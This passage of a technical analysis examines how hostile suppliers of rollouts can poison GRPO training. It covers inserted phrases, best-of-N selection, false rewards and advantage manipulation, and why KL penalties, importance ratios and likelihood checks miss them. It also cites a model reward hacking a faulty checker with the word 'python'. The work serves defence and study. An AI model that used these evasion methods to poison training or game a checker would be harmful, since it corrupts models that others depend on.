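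The KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of who wrote the text it learned from. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, the models at first produced mostly incoherent answers, so they had to change a good deal to answer in the required format. A penalty strong enough to prevent every large change would also have prevented them from learning that format.

### The pull on a single token

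A trainer cannot sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens in the batch. For each token, let $\rho$ now stand for its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. GRPO's estimate, often called k3, is

$$k = \rho - \log\rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The reference model is fixed, so $\nabla_\theta\rho = -\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log p$ and $\nabla_\theta\log\rho = -\nabla_\theta\log p$, which gives

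$$\nabla_\theta k = (1-\rho)\,\nabla_\theta \log p.$$

GRPO subtracts $\beta k$ from its objective. When the importance ratio is one, the token's whole gradient is therefore

$$\big[A - \beta(1-\rho)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log p.$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so $\rho = 1$ and the KL penalty does not reduce the first update on an inserted phrase.

As the token's probability rises, $\rho$ falls toward zero and the pull approaches but never exceeds $\beta$. The pull reaches 90% of this maximum when the probability has risen from 0.000001 to 0.00001, and a further rise to 0.5 adds almost nothing. With an advantage of 1, the reward term is about ten times stronger than the maximum pull if $\beta = 0.1$, and 25 times stronger if $\beta = 0.04$, the value *DeepSeekMath* used. Even on easy problems, the reward term is usually stronger. In a group of twelve responses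 scored 0 or 1, the smallest positive advantage is $1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.30.

The pull has no such limit when training has lowered a token's probability. If the probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.0001, then $\rho = 1{,}000$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty pushes the token up with a weight of about 100, whatever the response's reward. The policy samples this token only once in 10,000 draws, so the average push is small when it trains on its own text. But an attacker who supplies outside text can put the token in every response, and the clip does not apply to the KL term. The penalty could therefore help the attacker restore behaviour that training had removed, unless a log-probability check caught the improbable tokens first.

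Large values of $\rho$ can disrupt training even without an attacker. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the same estimator to diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in or refining many tokens at once. The computed likelihoods of whole responses were unstable, and the exponential in $\rho$ magnified this instability into occasional extreme spikes in the estimate and its gradient, which derailed training.

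### What the estimate averages to on foreign tokens

The average of $k$ equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$ only if the tokens come from $p$. Suppose the reference model gives "All" a probability of 0.001 at the start of a solution and the policy now gives it 0.1, with the same other word taking the rest in both cases. The true divergence is 0.37 nats. The estimate is 3.6 on responses that begin with "All" and 0.006 on the others. Text sampled from the policy begins with "All" 10% of the time, so the estimates average to the true divergence. If the text comes from another source, the average could be about ten times the true divergence when every response begins with "All", or close to zero when none do.

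*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares the common KL estimators and finds that they all give biased gradients on rollouts from other policies. Multiplying each token's estimate by its importance ratio would remove the bias for single tokens, but GRPO omits this.

The omission helps if the sampler reports its true probabilities. The ratio then shrinks the reward term for an improbable token and leaves the penalty at full strength. Take a token with probability 0.5 under the sampler and 0.0005 under the reference model, an advantage of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. The two forces balance when

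$$\frac{p}{0.5} = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{0.0005}{p}\right),$$

which happens at $p \approx 0.000505$. The penalty stops the token after a rise of 1%, and other updates would have to lift it to about 5% before the reward term won. Without the penalty, the true ratio would only have slowed the token down. If the sampler lies about its probabilities, or the trainer computes the denominator itself, the ratio returns to about one and so does the tenfold advantage of the reward term.

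### Where an inserted phrase settles

A batch also contains honest responses, and the penalty acts on those too. Suppose a share $f$ of the responses comes from an attacker and always opens with the phrase, the ratio is one, and the phrase makes honest answers neither better nor worse. Let $p$ be the policy's probability for the phrase's first token, which the reference model almost never writes. On the attacker's responses, the average push on that token's logit is $f(1-p)(A-\beta)$. On honest ones, the rewards contribute nothing on average and the penalty contributes $-(1-f)\,p\,\beta$. The two cancel at

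$$p = \frac{f(A-\beta)}{f(A-\beta) + (1-f)\beta}.$$

The table shows the resulting share of honest responses that open with the phrase.

| Attacker's share and average advantage | β = 0.01 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, A = 1.73 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 20% |
| 25%, A = 1 | 97% | 89% | 75% | near 0 |
| 25%, A = 0.30 | 91% | 68% | 40% | near 0 |
| 1%, A = 1 | 50% | 20% | 8% | near 0 |

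Without a KL penalty, nothing in this calculation keeps the phrase's probability from reaching 100%. The penalty therefore helps somewhat against a supplier with a small share of the batch, since the honest responses keep lowering that probability. Against a supplier with a quarter of the batch, the penalty needs a weight about as large as the advantage.

Blagoev and colleagues tested the case where a quarter of the batch is foreign. They repeated the attack that inserts "All hail to the thief", adding a KL term with $\beta = 0.01$ and then $\beta = 0.1$. They report that the KL term offered "minimal defense" and harmed learning when no attacker was present. The weak defense is consistent with the calculation, in which both weights leave the phrase in most responses.

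This was one attack on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an attacker who supplied edited answers throughout. It is good evidence that the usual penalty weights fail against a persistent attack of that size. It doesn't show whether a weight near 1 would have blocked the phrase, or whether the model could still have learned mathematics under that weight. The penalty should be even less effective against a false sum that the reference model already writes occasionally, because the fixed phrase is much less probable under the reference model.

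### The exponential optimum

A standard result about KL penalties describes where training ends up if it runs to the end. If a policy learns from its own samples and maximises expected reward minus $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$, its final odds between two responses $a$ and $b$ are

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

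For a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds change by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 2.7, so a large KL weight limits how far training can move the policy.

Two correct solutions, one with the phrase and one without, earn the same reward, so at this optimum their relative odds are the same as under the reference model. The phrase still spreads in practice because the attacker's samples break the assumption that the policy generated the text, which makes the policy drift toward the sampler again.

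GRPO departs from the formula even on its own samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that an unbiased estimate of a divergence need not have an unbiased gradient. The policy determines which samples appear as well as the value computed for each, and differentiating the estimate captures only the value. For k3, what remains is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p)$, with the two distributions swapped. The optimum is then

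$$p^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

The two optima differ most for rare text. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all the others earn 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the rewarded response's final probability.

| Probability under the reference model | Intended KL penalty | GRPO's estimator |
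|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The swapped divergence is large when the policy drops something the reference model often writes, but it hardly changes when the policy adds something the reference model almost never writes. In the last row, the intended penalty keeps a one-in-a-million response rare, while under GRPO's version that response comes to dominate. A policy training on its own samples would rarely produce such a response and so would have little chance to learn it, but a foreign sampler can supply it in every batch.

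These figures apply when the whole response is treated as a single choice. Tang and Munos add that for a response of many tokens, GRPO's penalty does not follow the gradient of either divergence over whole responses, because it leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens.

Normalising advantages moves GRPO further from the formula, which assumes fixed rewards, because the rewards GRPO uses then change as the policy improves. Dividing by the group's standard deviation widens the reward gap between right and wrong responses to 2 when half the responses are right and to 3.3 when 90% are. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2 raises the factor from 22,000 to about 490 million. When every response is right, the advantages are all zero and only the penalty acts.

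### Charging the reward instead

PPO's version subtracts the penalty from the reward. It commonly uses a different estimate, k1, which is $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ for each token, summed over the response. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1. When subtracted from the reward, k1 gives the correct gradient on the policy's own samples.

It also has a different effect on a token whose probability has risen, because the penalty keeps growing with the logarithm of the rise. If a phrase rises from a probability of $10^{-10}$ to 0.1, its total penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is 2.1, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. With a constant advantage of 1, the phrase would stop gaining probability after rising by a factor of 22,000, to about 0.000002. For a false "5" that starts at 0.001, the penalty can never exceed 0.69, so it stays smaller than the advantage.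 For the token that fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, the upward push is about 0.7 instead of 100.

By this calculation, k1 in the reward would protect much better than GRPO's term against very improbable insertions, but would hardly protect against plausible ones. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward trains better models than k3 in the loss, though no experiment here has tested it on hostile text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. At $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model.

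Training partly or completely collapsed at every weight tested when k3 was in the reward. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so it did not restrain the policy, and its noise made some runs unstable. An engineer who turns on a KL penalty as a safeguard therefore needs to know which estimator the library uses and whether it adds the term to the reward or the loss.

### Where the penalty helps

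The evidence for the penalty is better when the foreign rollouts simply come from older versions of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown with samplers set to run 5, 10 and 20 versions behind. With $\beta = 0.005$, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable in settings where it was unstable without a penalty. A seven-billion-parameter model gave the same result on mathematics at a lag of 10. A coefficient this small would do little against an inserted phrase. It may be enough here because the errors from stale weights aren't biased toward any particular phrase, so a weak pull toward a fixed reference policy can keep them from building up.

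Some objectives without a clip also seem to need the penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' Countdown experiments, two runs with neither a ratio nor a clip collapsed after about 120 to 180 steps, but a sufficiently strong KL term stabilised training. A weak penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$, did not prevent GRPO with one update per batch from collapsing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits the policy's average movement but not harmful individual updates. They tried only that one weight with GRPO and note that a stronger penalty might have delayed or prevented the collapse.

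Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, also dropped the ratio and the clip but kept the KL term. Training was stable on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the method beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons. They never removed the KL term, so the experiment doesn't show that it was necessary. Another variant kept the ratio, the clip and the KL term but ignored all negative advantages. With that variant, the smallest model collapsed within 20 steps, so the KL penalty doesn't guarantee stability.

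Shah and colleagues tried KL penalty weights from 0.05 to 1 on fresh rollouts, and higher weights gave lower scores. In a further test, where a model predicted the inputs or outputs of short programs, training without any penalty did best. The weights that would block a persistent attacker are at or above the top of this range, and learning from honest rollouts already suffers within it.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy at intervals is one way to recover the lost performance, and Shah and colleagues mention it in connection with asynchronous training. A reset makes $\rho$ equal to one for every token. It also copies any phrase the policy has picked up into the reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning that phrase.

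### Who still uses it

Practitioners differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a KL term like the one in the original GRPO as the default option in popular frameworks such as verl, and Shah and colleagues list settings for it in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. *DAPO* argues for dropping the term so that the model can explore more freely and training needs less memory. Zhang and colleagues leave it out by default because learning to reason often requires moving far from the starting model.

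Systems that accept outside rollouts have little of this protection. Gensyn's SAPO trained without a KL penalty. Prime Intellect, the company behind *INTELLECT-2*, seems to have removed the KL term entirely from its training library, Prime-RL, according to Shah and colleagues.

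## Which harmful rollouts pass every ratio and likelihood test?

Importance ratios, log-probability checks and KL penalties are all computed from token probabilities, so they can miss a harmful rollout if every token in it is plausible under the current policy. Someone may have picked the rollout out of many, given it a false reward, or used it to change the advantages of other responses.

### Choosing among honest responses

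A sampler can draw $N$ responses to a prompt from the current policy and submit the one that ranks highest on some trait, such as length. The policy generated every token, so every true ratio is 1, and every token passes the top-50 check. The overlong solutions that Blagoev and colleagues picked from 80 draws per question also passed this check.

A test of the whole response does little better. Even if the sampler submits whichever of its 80 draws has the lowest likelihood score $z$, that score averages about −2.4 when honest scores follow a normal distribution. With a cut-off of −3, the submitted response passes about nine times in ten.

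The distribution of submitted responses does differ from the policy's, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out by how much. Rank all possible responses by the trait, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's probability at or below a given rank. For one honest draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ independent draws lies below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. This density is also the factor by which selection makes a response at that rank more common. Writing $p_N$ for the distribution of submitted responses, the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

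$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N \,\|\, p) = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 80$ this is 4.38 − 0.99, or about 3.4 nats, which averages about 0.01 nats per token over a 300-token response.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers had long used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the sampler is unlikely to draw the same response twice, as with long solutions that differ in length. If the trait has only two equally likely values, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many responses the sampler draws.

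The bound also holds for any other way of choosing one of the $N$ draws. If the policy produces some set of responses with probability $s$, at least one draw falls in that set with probability $1-(1-s)^N$, and no rule can choose a response from the set more often than that. Choosing the highest-ranked draw reaches this limit for every set at the top of the ranking, so no other rule can produce a larger divergence.

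The next table gives the same formula's results for a yes-or-no trait when the sampler submits a response with the trait whenever it has one.

| Draws per submission | Bound in nats | Per token, 300 tokens | Trait in 1% of honest responses | Trait in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0006 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.005 | 10% | 40% |
| 80 | 3.4 | 0.011 | 55% | 98% |

A small divergence per token can therefore accompany a large change in the responses the trainer receives. To undo the selection, the trainer would have to give the most extreme response a weight of 1/80, but it gives that response full weight because the ratios are 1.

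Honest samplers often differ from the trainer by more than the bound for 80 draws. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the eight-bit sampler's error of 0.02 nats per token added up to 8.9 nats on long responses. With a stale sampler, the gap over a whole response grew by about 0.7 nats per training step, so five steps of lag were enough to match the bound. Only the 16-bit sampler's numerical discrepancy, below 0.001 nats per token, was clearly smaller. Even with a 16-bit sampler, the selection would not be detectable from the ratio, because the ratio compares two models' probabilities for the submitted text and does not depend on the 79 responses that the sampler discarded.

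A trainer that knows which trait to look for can detect the selection by comparing samplers. The longest of 80 draws is on average at the 98.8th percentile of honest lengths. Ten honest responses would average the 50th percentile, give or take 9 points, so a supplier with ten selected responses would stand out. Clearing an honest supplier is even easier. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the divergence in the opposite direction as $N - 1 - \log N$, which is about 75 nats for 80 draws. It is this large because an ordinary response is almost never the longest of 80. But there are many possible traits, and a supplier may have selected for one that nobody measures.

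Assigned randomness works for any trait, because a supplier who must use the coordinator's noise has only one valid draw for each rollout. In Fanucci and El Hassani's scheme, a supplier can still look at a whole group and decline to submit it, though it then forfeits its pay. The noise depends on the prompt and the checkpoint but not on the supplier, so a coordinator could in principle reassign an abandoned group and recover much the same responses. Jaghouar and colleagues used a weaker form of assignment. They seeded each node's choice of questions with its address, the training step and its number of submissions so far, which prevented nodes from picking easy questions. The seed did not fix the answers, so a node could draw several for a question and keep one.

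Selection also happens without bad intent. Systems that filter responses by reward, or defer long ones to a later batch, make the contents of a batch depend on how the responses turned out. Li and colleagues list this selection as a source of mismatch separate from old weights and numerical error, and they address it by forming batches without regard to the outcome.

### A false reward on a valid response

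The importance ratio does not include the reward, which enters GRPO only through the advantage. In the earlier group of eight responses, the two correct ones had advantages of +1.73 and the others had −0.58. If someone reports one wrong response as correct, that response and the two correct ones each get +1.29. The ratios and likelihood scores stay the same, and the clip is inactive at a ratio of one.

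Jaghouar and colleagues checked that the rewards and advantages suppliers reported were within preset bounds. Such bounds can stop one extreme reward from distorting the advantages of the other responses in its group. If one of twelve responses had a reward of 1,000 and the others 0 or 1, the other eleven would all have advantages of about −0.30, and the advantages of correct and wrong responses among them would differ by only 0.004. But 0 and 1 are both valid rewards, so a bounds check cannot detect a wrong answer that a supplier reports as right. For programming problems, the suppliers' own machines ran the code that the model had written.

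Recomputing the reward would expose the false report. For mathematics, this only requires comparing the final answer with the answer key, which takes far less compute than generating the solution. Fanucci and El Hassani's coordinator grades every response itself instead of accepting rewards from suppliers. In Blagoev and colleagues' system, each participant scores the responses it receives. Keeping the answer key from suppliers adds little protection against selected or edited text. Blagoev and colleagues tested two attacks in which the attackers had no key and treated the most common answer among several attempts as correct, and both attacks still worked.

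The trainer's own checker makes mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the one the checker gives, $\rho^+$ the rate at which it accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If the errors depend on nothing but whether the answer is correct, then

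$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R] = \rho^+ + J R, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Every response receives the constant $\rho^+$ on average, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. This leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$, which is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the signal again. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training under such errors and finds that they mainly change how long learning takes, as long as $J$ is positive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use known error rates to correct the reward so that its average is correct.

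In practice, tolerance for flipped rewards varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on the benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. An eight-billion-parameter model from another family collapsed when 30% were flipped.

A dishonest supplier breaks the assumption behind these results. If it reports all its own answers as correct, its $\rho^+$ is 1 while everyone else's may be near 0, and subtracting a shared group mean does not remove the difference. The supplier can also make the reward depend on a trait of the text. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct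 checker. It had found the word by itself and learned to write it instead of solving the problem. When the checker made this kind of error only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

There is some evidence that clipping reduces the damage from false rewards. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, randomly flipped rewards lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points when training used a KL penalty but no clip. Restoring the clip in a short test recovered about 6 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling (skipping groups whose responses all score the same) did no better than plain GRPO on data whose labels were actually wrong. The two findings are compatible because plain GRPO already has a clip. Limiting how far each batch moves the policy may well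 make noisy training more stable, but the limit applies equally to responses with true and false rewards.

### What a discarded response leaves behind

If the trainer correctly identifies a foreign response and gives all its tokens zero gradient but leaves its reward in the group, that reward still affects the other responses through the group's mean and standard deviation.

If a group has nine honest responses and three are correct, the mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/3 \times 2/3} \approx 0.47$. A correct response then has an advantage of $(1 - 1/3)/0.47 \approx 1.41$, and a wrong one has −0.71. After adding three foreign responses with a reward of 1, six of the twelve responses have a reward of 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. Masking the foreign responses after computing the advantages removes their gradients,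 but the honest responses keep the altered advantages.

| Rewards in the group | Honest and correct | Honest and wrong | Mean over the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest responses | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| With three foreign responses, all rewarded | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| With three foreign responses, none rewarded | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.19 |

In this example, the gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong response hardly changes, from 2.12 for the nine honest responses alone to 2 with the three rewarded responses added. The larger change is the constant added to every honest advantage. If the honest responses come from slightly older weights or different software, this constant makes the policy drift away from its honest samplers when the mean honest advantage is −0.33 and toward them when it is +0.19.

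The effect is clearer in a group where all nine honest responses are wrong. On their own, they would contribute nothing to the update. Adding three rewarded foreign responses gives each honest one an advantage of −0.58. After the trainer masks the foreign tokens, the update lowers the probability of the nine honest responses without directly raising that of a better one, so the probability shifts to whatever else the policy might have written.

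The remedy is to compute the mean and standard deviation from the accepted responses only. In the example, this restores the advantages of +1.41 and −0.71. The checks must finish before the trainer computes the advantages, which can require an extra pass. Fanucci and El Hassani's trainer obtains the match rate from the same pass that computes the gradient, so it drops a rejected rollout from the loss after the advantages for its group of 16 have already been computed. Including rejected rollouts in the normalisation has little effect when they are rare. With 15 honest rollouts, five of them correct, one rejected rollout that had earned a reward changes the advantages from +1.41 and −0.71 to +1.29 and −0.77.

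Excluding rollouts first can introduce its own bias. A likelihood check may reject honest but unusual solutions, and if those are correct more often than the rest, the accepted responses make the policy look worse on that problem than it is.

Blagoev and colleagues' judge model keeps rejected responses in the group with a reward of zero. In the example, this would give the honest responses the advantages in the table's last row and the three rejected ones −0.58 each. The policy learns to avoid what the judge objected to, which may help explain why the honest models unlearned the false sums. The drawback is that the honest responses have a positive mean advantage.

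The trainer can measure how much a supplier has influenced the advantages of responses it did not write by recomputing them without that supplier's rewards and comparing the two sets. This is impossible if the supplier provided the whole group, because no other rewards are left to normalise against.

### A standard that moves with training

A likelihood check compares each response with the current policy, which changes during training. Text that the check would have rejected early in a run can pass later because the policy has partly learned it.

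In the earlier example of five tokens inserted into a 300-token response, the check can weaken long before anyone could notice the phrase in the model's own output. When each token had a probability of about 0.00001, the average score was −4.1, and about one edited response in eight passed a cut-off of −3. If training on the responses that pass raises each token's probability to 0.00024, the average score rises to −3 and half of the edited responses pass. At that point the policy would write the five tokens in a row only about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Each further response that passes weakens the check more. Scanning five tokens at a time keeps working much longer. With a cut-off six standard deviations below expectation, the scan would flag the phrase until each token had a probability of about 0.12.

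Importance ratios have the same weakness when the trainer recomputes the denominator for every batch.

Selection can accumulate in the same way without ever involving an improbable token. Suppose the policy learns to reproduce the submitted responses exactly, and the sampler then selects again from the new policy. Choosing the best of $N$ from a policy that already writes like the best of $N$ is equivalent to choosing the best of $N^2$ from the original. After $k$ rounds, the divergence from the original policy is at most

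$$k\log N - 1 + N^{-k}.$$

With only two draws per submission, each round shifts the distribution by at most 0.19 nats, or 0.0006 nats per token over 300 tokens. That is less than the upper limit Li and colleagues give for the numerical discrepancy of a 16-bit sampler. Twenty rounds amount to choosing the best of about a million responses from the original policy, a divergence of up to 12.9 nats. Real training only partly copies the submitted text, and honest responses dilute it, so the same change would take more rounds. But each round would be just as hard to detect with a check that uses the latest weights.

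Once the policy has learned the habit, comparing samplers also stops revealing which supplier introduced it, because honest samplers download the new weights and start to produce the habit themselves.

The only remaining evidence comes from comparing the current policy with its past. A trainer can score current responses with a checkpoint from early in the run, or measure how often various traits appear in stored batches from different dates. Both require keeping old checkpoints or batches that a running system does not need. The servers that distributed weights for *INTELLECT-2* held only the last five checkpoints, and Fanucci and El Hassani, who check rollouts against the latest checkpoint only, did not log the policy's divergence from the starting model. A large divergence would not by itself indicate harm, because reinforcement learning is supposed to make some improbable text likely,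 so someone still has to read what the model has started to write and decide whether it is acceptable.
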